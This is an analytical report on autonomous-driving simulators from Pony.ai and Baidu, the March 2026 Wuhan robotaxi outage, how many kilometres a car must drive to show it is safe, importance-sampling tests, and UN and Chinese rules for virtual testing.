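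The larger difference is that Baidu added its two traffic networks outside the generator. A developer who wants to use OmniDreams to test interactions has to supply a good traffic model, and the paper has no measurements of how realistic the traffic in its tests was.

NVIDIA has released the code and a trained model for OmniDreams, and AlpaSim is also open source. Anyone with suitable hardware can test the single-camera version of OmniDreams, as Baidu's team did. According to Baidu, this was still the only version available in November 2026, so outsiders cannot repeat the four-camera results without training a model themselves. In its technical report, Baidu does not offer code or a trained model for Apollo World.

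### Learning to drive at Pony.ai

Pony.ai describes its simulator as a place where its driving software learns. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, a post on its blog, the company argues that a network trained to imitate people is not good enough for a car with no human backup. People drive imperfectly, and a network that imitates them correctly 99% of the time may still run a red light in the other 1%. Pony.ai wants its software to drive well, even if it drives differently from a person.

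Pony.ai trains its driving network by reinforcement learning, the method Baidu used on its simulated traffic. The company's press release *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving*, published by AAP, says that Pony.ai has been building this training system, PonyWorld, since 2020.

According to the blog post, such a system needs a score that captures good driving, an accurate model of how the robotaxi and the vehicles around it move, and realistic reactions from other drivers. Pony.ai says the score has to be learned instead of written as rules. The system needs realistic reactions because a driver in the next lane may yield, speed up, hesitate or hold course when the robotaxi starts to merge. In KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Pony.ai's chief technology officer also argues against judging simulators by how realistic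 they look, because a photorealistic simulator may be of little use if the score is wrong or the other drivers behave unrealistically.

Pony.ai acknowledges that if the simulator is inaccurate, driving software trained in it may learn the wrong behaviour and end up worse than software that only imitates people. If the simulator were used only for testing, the same fault might let a bad version of the software pass, but it would not have caused the bad driving. Software trained in a simulator also needs a separate test, which Pony.ai does not describe.

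The learned score adds another source of error because it is itself a network, and reinforcement learning tends to find actions that such a network rates too highly. Engineers also can't read it the way they can read a score written as rules, though rules may miss something important. Pony.ai doesn't explain what it trained the score on or how it checks the score.

The blog post opens with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later compares human driving data to amateur games that a top player no longer learns from. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty. A Go program practises under the same rules as a real match, so moves that win in practice also work in a match, but a driving program practises against an estimate of how people behave, which may be wrong.

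### Where the practice traffic comes from

Pony.ai argues that its driverless fleet provides data that recordings of human drivers cannot, because people react differently to a car that doesn't drive like a human. In its view, only a company with many driverless cars on the road can learn how traffic treats a robotaxi and use that information to improve its simulator. Pony.ai says some of its largest safety gains came after its driverless cars were operating at scale.

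The first part of the argument is plausible and applies equally to Baidu. But Pony.ai's fleet data has the same gap as Baidu's, because it covers only reactions to the software that was driving at the time. Reinforcement learning makes the gap more serious, since it is meant to find new ways to drive. Pony.ai's further claim that competitors without a driverless fleet cannot catch up is a sales argument, and the company gives no figures for the safety gains.

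*Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) summarises three ways of producing training scenes that Bo Xiao, Pony.ai's head of AI research and development, described at a conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. Software labels the fleet's recordings so that engineers can search them for particular situations. It can also reconstruct a recorded encounter and change the road users' positions and movements, turning one incident at a junction into hundreds or thousands of variations. Generative models create new scenes with extreme weather and rare road users, drawing partly on data from the internet. Waymo uses Genie 3 for a similar reason.

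Pony.ai does not specify which sensors' data these scenes include. Its driving network turns sensor data directly into driving actions, so training the whole network in simulation would require generated sensor data. Training only the part that chooses actions would not require it and would take much less compute. The published descriptions are compatible with either approach.

### A simulator that shows which way to adjust

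Ordinary reinforcement learning wastes many attempts because a low score shows that something went wrong but not how to correct it. Xiao presented what Pony.ai calls a Differentiable World Model, in which a program can calculate how a small change in an action would affect the result.

Braking at a stop line shows the principle. A car travelling at speed *v* with constant braking *a* stops after a distance of

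d = v² / (2a)

At 10 metres per second and with braking of 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres. If the line is 12 metres away, ordinary reinforcement learning would try harder and softer braking and compare the scores. A differentiable simulator also provides the slope:

change in d / change in a = −v² / (2a²) ≈ −3.1 metres for each additional m/s²

To stop half a metre sooner, the car should brake about 0.16 m/s² harder. The program finds the direction and approximate size of the correction from one attempt. In a real training system, the same calculation covers many moments of driving and millions of network parameters.

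Pony.ai says this makes training about ten times as efficient, but has not published the comparison. The company recommends the method for structured and common situations, and ordinary reinforcement learning for complex ones that are hard to model, so the advantage is probably greatest where driving is easiest to describe. Another driver often either gives way or doesn't. Merging slightly earlier may therefore change nothing until, at some point, it makes the other driver brake, so the slope gives little useful guidance. Baidu's team had a similar problem training its traffic network, which chose between fixed motion segments, and needed a workaround.

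### The evidence for PonyWorld

Pony.ai unveiled PonyWorld 2.0, the current version of its world model, in April 2026 (Gasgoo, *Pony.ai Unveils PonyWorld World Model 2.0*, 2026). According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company already uses it across its driverless fleet and in its research. That would be a larger practical commitment to training in simulation than any Baidu or NVIDIA has described.

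However, the only public evidence is the company's own statements. Pony.ai has not published how often its cars crash before and after such training, how its software compares with a version that only imitates human drivers, or how closely the simulated traffic matches recordings. Its driverless cars operate in several cities, which is evidence that the software works well enough for those services. But it's unclear how much of that ability came from the simulator, because the software also benefits from recorded data, better sensors and years of fixes by engineers.

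The main new feature of PonyWorld 2.0 is what the company calls self-diagnosis. For each driving action, the network also produces a structured statement of intent, such as slowing down because a pedestrian on the right may be about to cross. It learns actions and intentions together. The system then compares intentions with results and sorts failures by cause. The car may have carried out the right intention badly, or the intention may have been wrong. Sometimes it was wrong because simulated people reacted differently from real ones, in which case the simulator needs correcting.

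The system can then request more recordings from the test team, for example at junctions where driving becomes unstable in low afternoon sun with pedestrians and two-wheelers about. Engineers use the recordings to correct the generated scenes and retrain the software.

If the diagnosis is reliable, Pony.ai has made progress on distinguishing driving errors from unrealistic traffic, which Baidu's team lists as future work. Suppose a robotaxi pulls out because it predicts that a van will brake, and the van keeps going. The robotaxi's stated intention is the same whether unrealistic traffic in the simulator trained it to predict braking or the van's driver was not paying attention. Telling the two apart takes many similar real encounters, not the stated intention alone, and Pony.ai has not reported how many encounters it uses or how often the diagnosis is correct.

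## The Wuhan robotaxi outage of 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. As of early September, Baidu had not explained the cause. The most likely explanation is a fault in the connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which Apollo World, as published, does not simulate.

### What happened on 31 March

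At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes widespread congestion caused by cars that had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Police reported no injuries. Videos online showed rear-end collisions, according to Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Jiemian News, 2026).

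A traffic police officer said in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper that at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters story on GDN Online. The Associated Press, in The Republic, attributes "more than 100" to a police statement, but *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, says the number was unclear. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, its largest fleet, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). The confirmed minimum is at most a tenth of that fleet, though Baidu has not disclosed how many cars were on the road that evening.

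Passengers could open the doors, but this was little help on an expressway. One passenger, a 26-year-old livestreamer, told Bloomberg that he needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. An hour later, with the traffic still too dangerous for him to get out, he called the police, who found a driver to move the car to safety. Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Jiemian that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app showed the trip as active the whole time. His car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

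Apollo Go's customer service did not seem to know what was happening. A representative told City News Service that they could look into a problem only with a vehicle number, and claimed not to know of a wider malfunction (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Customer service told Jiemian that operations had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that Apollo Go had suspended service citywide, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

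### The missing explanation

Police said their preliminary finding was a suspected "system failure". On 2 April, staff at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that an investigation had begun and the authorities would publish its conclusions. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by 24 July, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not explained the cause or said what it had fixed.

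Baidu came closest to explaining the outage in what it told passengers that night. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, Lu heard an automated voice message attributing the problem to a "network issue", and a customer service agent told another passenger that there was a network fault.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central computers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Lu's account fits this, since his car could still move once the SOS system had responded. But the "network issue" in the message to passengers could refer to the mobile network, Baidu's servers or something else, so the message does not establish the cause. Some later Chinese accounts present a cloud failure as fact. One, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the news site 凤凰网, says the lost connection triggered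 a safety response that stopped the cars, but cites no source.

An industry insider quoted by The Paper also thought the cars had probably stopped by design, after a safety self-check. If so, whatever triggered the check was one problem, and stopping in a traffic lane was another. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

### The freeze on permits

In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless Level 4 vehicles. Its unnamed sources said three agencies, including the industry ministry, had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations and improve safety monitoring. According to The Star's version of the report, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies could not add cars to their fleets, start test projects or expand to new cities. Existing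 services could continue, and Pony.ai and its competitor WeRide said theirs were running normally.

The government did not announce the freeze, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg described the freeze as at least the second pause connected with Baidu. Regulators had frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

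By 24 July, some cities were gradually issuing permits again, according to Bloomberg's sources, after an industry-wide review that ended in late June. One of the first went to the self-driving company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had revised its rules for Level 4 vehicles in May, effective 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). Apollo Go's city count rose from 27 in May to 30 in October, but the count includes cities abroad, so it does not show whether Baidu has received new permits in mainland China.

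Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could book rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily found that the service worked in one of them, but that users in another waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅网 still described Wuhan as preparing a phased return in November, so the summer rides were probably a limited trial.

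### Driving faults and fleet-wide faults

The outage blocked roads across Wuhan at the same time, whereas a robotaxi that misses a pedestrian endangers the people near that car. A human driver who has a medical emergency creates one hazard, but a fleet-wide failure can create hundreds (The Next Web, 2026). Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that such incidents involve "entirely new types of risk".

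A simple calculation shows why separate driving faults cannot explain what happened. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment, independently of the others. On average, one car is stuck. The chance that at least 100 are stuck together is no more than

C(1000, 100) × 0.001¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁶¹

where C(1000, 100) is the number of ways to choose 100 cars out of 1,000. This is effectively zero, so the cars must have had a common cause. If they all depend on one server that fails on one evening in 1,000, the chance of a mass stoppage on any given evening is also one in 1,000, however well each car drives.

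Common measures of safety can miss this kind of failure. In its first-quarter results, published in May, Baidu (2026) reported more than 330 million autonomous kilometres "with an outstanding safety record". If a hundred cars stop and nobody is hurt, the stopped cars add to neither the distance driven nor the number of injuries.

### What Apollo World would and would not catch

The simulator in the technical report *Apollo World* models one robotaxi, its driving software and sensors, and the surrounding traffic. The report does not describe a connection to Baidu's servers or a remote operator.

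| Fault | Does the published simulator test it? | What Baidu would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a pedestrian | Yes | – |
| The software merges into too small a gap | Yes, if the traffic reacts realistically | – |
| A car loses its connection | No | A simulated connection that engineers can cut |
| A server fails or becomes overloaded | No | A copy of the server software |
| Remote help comes too late | No | Operators, or a model of their delays |
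| Many robotaxis stop at once | No | Many robotaxis that share the same servers |

The simulator can reproduce each step of a crash caused by a missed pedestrian. It generates an image of someone stepping off the kerb, the software fails to detect the person and sends no brake command, and the simulated car hits them. It can't reproduce a lost connection this way because the virtual car has no connection, though Baidu may have built more than it has published. 机器之心 wrote after the launch that several virtual cars could take orders at the same time, which would require some form of central dispatch, but not necessarily the same servers that the real cars use.

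If Zhu is right about the cause, Apollo World as published would not have revealed the fault, however far the virtual cars drove. If the cause was instead a faulty update to the driving software, Apollo World might have revealed it, because a virtual car running the new version could have stopped in its lane. But the simulation would have had to include whatever triggered the fault, such as an unusual message from a server.

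Baidu's test cars presumably use the same kind of connection as its taxis, so the 700,000 kilometres that each new version drives before release also test that connection. If Baidu replaces some of those kilometres with virtual ones, it loses part of this test. However, a few dozen test cars do not put the same load on the servers as a fleet of 1,000.

### How the simulator could test a lost connection

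Apollo World could still help with the second problem, the decision to stop in a traffic lane. Engineers could simulate a ride on an elevated expressway, cut the car's connection at a random moment and see whether it continues to the next exit, pulls over or stops where it is. They could repeat this in heavy traffic, at night and on stretches without a hard shoulder, which would be dangerous to try on a real expressway.

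But the simulated traffic might make the result look too good. At 80 km/h, an alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop behind a stationary robotaxi. A driver who looks at a phone for another two seconds needs almost 120 metres. In its default mode, Agent Dynamics would usually simulate the alert driver, and the simulator's collision checks would remove most of the remaining crashes. The simulation would therefore tend to leave out rear-end collisions like those in the Wuhan videos. Engineers would have to switch off these checks and add inattentive drivers to find out how dangerous a stop in the lane is.

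A Chinese draft standard may make such tests more important. According to the 凤凰网 column, the version completed on 16 June requires a self-driving system to respond safely on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A company could demonstrate this one car at a time, which suits Apollo World.

### When every car asks for help at once

A fleet can also fail when every car does what its designers intended. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis caused a large traffic jam. The cars can cross junctions with dead lights on their own, but Tech Brew explains that they sometimes request confirmation from a remote team first. Many cars sent requests at once, and the mobile network was also down.

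If 40 operators can each answer one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. A test with a single virtual car would not reveal this backlog, because an operator would answer its request immediately.

Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that the cars in the jam also got in the way of emergency vehicles. The head of San Francisco's emergency department complained at a hearing in March that police and other responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo has since updated its software.

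Apollo Go also depends on remote staff. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, remote drivers at Baidu's support centre in Wuhan assist cars that need help. If the connection failed on 31 March, those drivers may have been unable to reach the cars when passengers needed them. Remote operators also watch Apollo Go's driverless tests in Hong Kong, so Baidu has to plan for the same problem there.

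Baidu could test the servers and the support centre without a world model. A thousand simple programs could send positions and requests for help to a copy of the servers, and engineers could then slow the copy down or switch it off. Such a test needs no camera images or lidar data, so it would take far less computing than a thousand virtual rides. It would show how long cars wait for an answer, but not what happens on the road in the meantime. Engineers could simulate that by feeding the measured delays into Apollo World.

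### Whether anyone blamed Baidu's testing

After the outage, Zhu criticised the way the cars stopped and the slow response. An unnamed industry analyst told Jiemian that companies should review their plans for getting passengers out and their backup systems in the cars, on the servers and in the connections between them. Such a review could include testing, but none of the experts quoted after the outage blamed the failure on Baidu's simulators or test mileage. The regulators' reported instructions concerned self-reviews and safety monitoring, not simulation.

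Baidu has not publicly connected the outage with Apollo World. The technical report does not mention the stranded cars in Wuhan, and gives the limits of recorded drives as the reason for building the simulator. Baidu presented Apollo World seven months after the outage, but the timing alone is not evidence that the outage led to it.

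## When a virtual test counts as evidence of safety

Apollo World can simulate a missed pedestrian or a misjudged merge, but not the servers behind a robotaxi fleet. Suppose Baidu tested new software over millions of virtual kilometres and recorded no serious crash. This would be evidence of safety only if an unsafe car would probably have crashed over that distance and the simulated streets were about as dangerous as real ones.

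### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculated the distance for real roads. They started from the US death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a probability *F* of causing a death in any one mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than the average, it has to complete a distance that a car with the average death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

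(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

That is about 443 million kilometres. Simulating that distance would take about 12 years at 100,000 kilometres a day, the most Baidu says Apollo World can do. In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 real cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as the average would have a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or almost 400 years at Baidu's maximum rate.

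Driverless Future, a site on self-driving cars, objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths. This makes sense because deaths in the same crash are not independent events. The correction raises the distance only to 291 million miles.

Baidu road-tests each software version for an average of more than 700,000 kilometres before release, which is about 0.16% of that distance. A version ten times as deadly as the average US driver would still have roughly a 95% chance of completing 700,000 kilometres without killing anyone.

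Less serious outcomes are easier to measure. The US rate in 2013 was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, or about 6.3 million kilometres. Apollo Go's real fleet drives that far in under three weeks.

### Making dangerous situations more common

Most of the 443 million kilometres would be uneventful. A simulator can save time by producing dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, but the crash rate then comes out much too high. Engineers can correct it with importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight:

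weight = probability of the situation in real traffic / its probability in the test

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and the software crashes in 2% of those cases. Engineers would have to simulate about 50 million ordinary encounters to see 100 crashes. If the simulator makes one driver in ten cut in, 50,000 encounters are enough. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, and the corrected rate is

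100 × 0.001 / 50,000 = 0.000002

This is two crashes per million encounters, the same as in ordinary traffic.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to continuous driving. In the simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally drive as people did in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one nearby vehicle does something dangerous.

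The team interfered so rarely because each altered choice can change the weight of the whole drive. That weight is the product of the ratios for every choice that every vehicle makes. If 100 choices were each 10% more likely in real traffic than in the test, the weight would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a single crash could dominate the result. Choices that the network does not change have a ratio of 1, so they do not affect the weight.

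The network has to learn which moments matter, but very few moments come close to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In the basic highway test, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. Mcity, part of the University of Michigan, where most of the team worked, gives the example of keeping a moment when another driver runs a red light.

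The team measured how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
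| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the first row, the tests in ordinary traffic add up to 76 million kilometres and the accelerated ones to about 36,000. At 100,000 kilometres a day, the tests in ordinary traffic would take two years and the accelerated ones about nine hours. These tests counted any crash that caused at least property damage, so they did not measure a death rate.

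For that highway, the team also checked whether weighting the accelerated tests gave the same crash rate as ordinary traffic. It ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the car crashed in about one in six million. It also ran 3.15 million accelerated tests, and the car crashed in about one in 300. After weighting, the accelerated rate matched the ordinary rate within the margin of error. This is good evidence for the method, although the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes.

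The results from the tracks look more impressive but are less certain. A real Lincoln drove on the tracks and reacted to simulated vehicles. Nobody could drive 25 million such tests, so the figures for ordinary traffic must be calculated. The margin of error is also based only on the crashes that happened. If the network seldom produces a certain kind of crash, 117 tests may not include it, and readers couldn't tell from the estimate or its margin that it was missing.

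### What the weights cannot correct

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match simulated ordinary traffic on average. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from recorded driving. But if the simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, both the ordinary and the accelerated tests will give the same wrong crash rate. The study also focused on surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work.

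Importance sampling also requires that the test be able to produce every situation that could end in a crash, because weighting cannot account for crashes that never happen in the test. By default, Apollo World does not meet this condition, because its bias toward the most likely move and its collision checks almost rule out inattentive drivers who hit the robotaxi.

Baidu could come closer to producing evidence of safety by switching on random choices and relaxing the checks. For each motion segment it chooses, the simulator could store the segment's probability both before and after engineers make the traffic more aggressive, then calculate the weight from those two probabilities.

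The probabilities for real traffic also have to be right. Baidu chose about 41% of the training frames for its traffic networks because road users were interacting in them, so interactions are probably more common in the training data than on the road. To measure how often dangerous situations occur, Baidu would have to count them in the fleet's complete records.

### Whether a company can test with its own data

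Developers argue that simulation has no good alternative for testing the most dangerous events, such as Liang Wang's example of a child who darts across the road. Kalra and Paddock partly support this argument. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods, though some uncertainty will remain even with those.

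The main objection is that a simulator built from a company's own recordings can share the blind spots of its driving software. Suppose a fleet has never recorded an unlit horse-drawn cart at night, so the driving software has not learned to recognise one and the traffic model has not learned to produce one. The software could then pass every virtual test and still hit a cart on the road. Waymo made a similar argument for building its simulator on a model trained on general video.

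Even a large fleet misses many rare events. If something happens once in a billion kilometres, the chance that Apollo Go's 390 million kilometres do not include it is

e^(−0.39) ≈ 68%

About one person dies on US roads for every 148 million kilometres driven. A danger this rare would therefore raise the death rate by less than a sixth, even if it were always fatal. But there may be dozens of such dangers, and the fleet would have missed about two thirds of them.

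The objection is much stronger against a passed test than a failed one. When the software hits a virtual cyclist, an engineer can check whether a real cyclist could have behaved that way. If so, Baidu has found a fault, even if the simulator gets the frequency of such scenes wrong. But whether software that passes in simulation would also pass on a real road depends on everything the simulator left out. The developers' argument therefore supports using simulation to find faults, but gives little support for treating virtual kilometres as proof that few faults remain.

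### Comparing simulated and real driving

A company can partly check a simulator's accuracy by running the same test in the simulator and on a track. Suppose a dummy pedestrian moves in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the simulated car stops four metres short of the dummy but the real car stops only one metre short, the simulator is overestimating the safety margin, perhaps because its brakes respond too quickly or its camera images are too clear.

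*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to driver assistance systems, which support a human driver. The paper argues for virtual approval tests because physical ones, though accurate, are slow, expensive and hard to extend to many situations. However, driver assistance is easier to test this way than a robotaxi, because its approval tests can use fixed manoeuvres that engineers repeat on a track. A good match between virtual and physical results in those tests would not show that simulated drivers at a busy junction react like real ones.

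The studies of Waymo-supported, Tongji and NVIDIA simulators compared how driving software behaved with different versions of a scene, such as real and generated images. They did not compare crash rates in simulation with those on public roads, which would take a long time because serious crashes are rare. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent challenges, along with prediction errors that build up over time.

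Near misses would be more practical to compare. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events

If a robotaxi brakes hard once every 1,000 kilometres, engineers would need about 96,000 kilometres of real driving to record 96 hard-braking events, much less than Baidu already drives for each software version. Engineers could also compare how close other vehicles came and how much time was left before a collision. Feng and colleagues used both measures for near misses.

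A mismatch would show that the simulator is wrong, but a match would be less conclusive. Even if the simulator produced the right number of near misses, Baidu's collision checks could cause it to turn too few of them into crashes.

### What the UN rules require of a simulator

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the countries held two votes on identical requirements because two international agreements with different members cover vehicle rules. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so once one country approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others. The 1998 agreement has no such recognition. China, the United States and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement.

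The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The version under the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Each country has to decide how to bring it into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

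Both versions require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual tests can be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools meet credibility criteria. The manufacturer also has to test on tracks and real roads.

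The law firm Sidley describes how this works in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), its analysis of the draft. Authorities have to understand a simulator's limitations well enough to know how far they can rely on its results. They examine whether the test environment is suitable, and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. For example, if a simulated car stops in a suspiciously short distance on wet asphalt, an authority could ask to see the same stop on a track.

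Assessors also look at all the tests together. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by a company that sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs, which require the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and real-world results to be sufficient for the claims in the safety case. Coverage means how well the tests represent the situations the car will meet, including those at the limits of the conditions it can handle. Driving 100,000 virtual kilometres a day on easy roads would therefore add little to a safety case.

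According to Sidley, the draft rules set no numerical performance requirements, so they contain no equivalent of RAND's 275 million miles. For instance, they require that the system's driving not cause a collision, but give no acceptable crash rate. The manufacturer must explain its own methods, measures and targets for coverage, and the authority judges whether they are reasonable. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

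This flexibility makes sense for simulation, because developers could tune their software to any fixed list of virtual tests. But it may also lead one authority to accept a simulator that another would reject. The requirement to justify virtual results is older than the new regulations. Of two rules published on EUR-Lex, an EU rule for fully automated vehicles sets out criteria for assessing them, and a UN rule on driver assistance has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

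Regulators are still working out the details of virtual testing. At a May 2026 workshop on introducing it across UN vehicle rules, participants listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still needed to agree on, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). A company can hardly show that its simulator is accurate enough until someone decides how large an error is acceptable.

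The standards organisation ISO has a final draft standard for assessing virtual test environments, including closed-loop ones. The draft does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle mechanics. Even if Apollo World met the standard, Baidu would still need separate evidence that the lidar data Apollo World generates is accurate.

### What China requires

China helped lead the work on the global regulation with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Since China is not part of the 1958 agreement, national rules matter most for Apollo Go's home market.

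At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the country was basing its own regulation on the global draft and adding more detailed provisions. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs does not specify what these provisions require of simulators. If China keeps the structure of the global draft, Baidu will have to show that Apollo World is credible and support its virtual results with track and road tests. The provisions could also include the numerical limits that the UN rules leave out.

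To use virtual rides as evidence that it meets the draft standard's requirement on lost connections, Baidu would also have to compare simulated failures with real ones. It could start with the records of the Wuhan outage.
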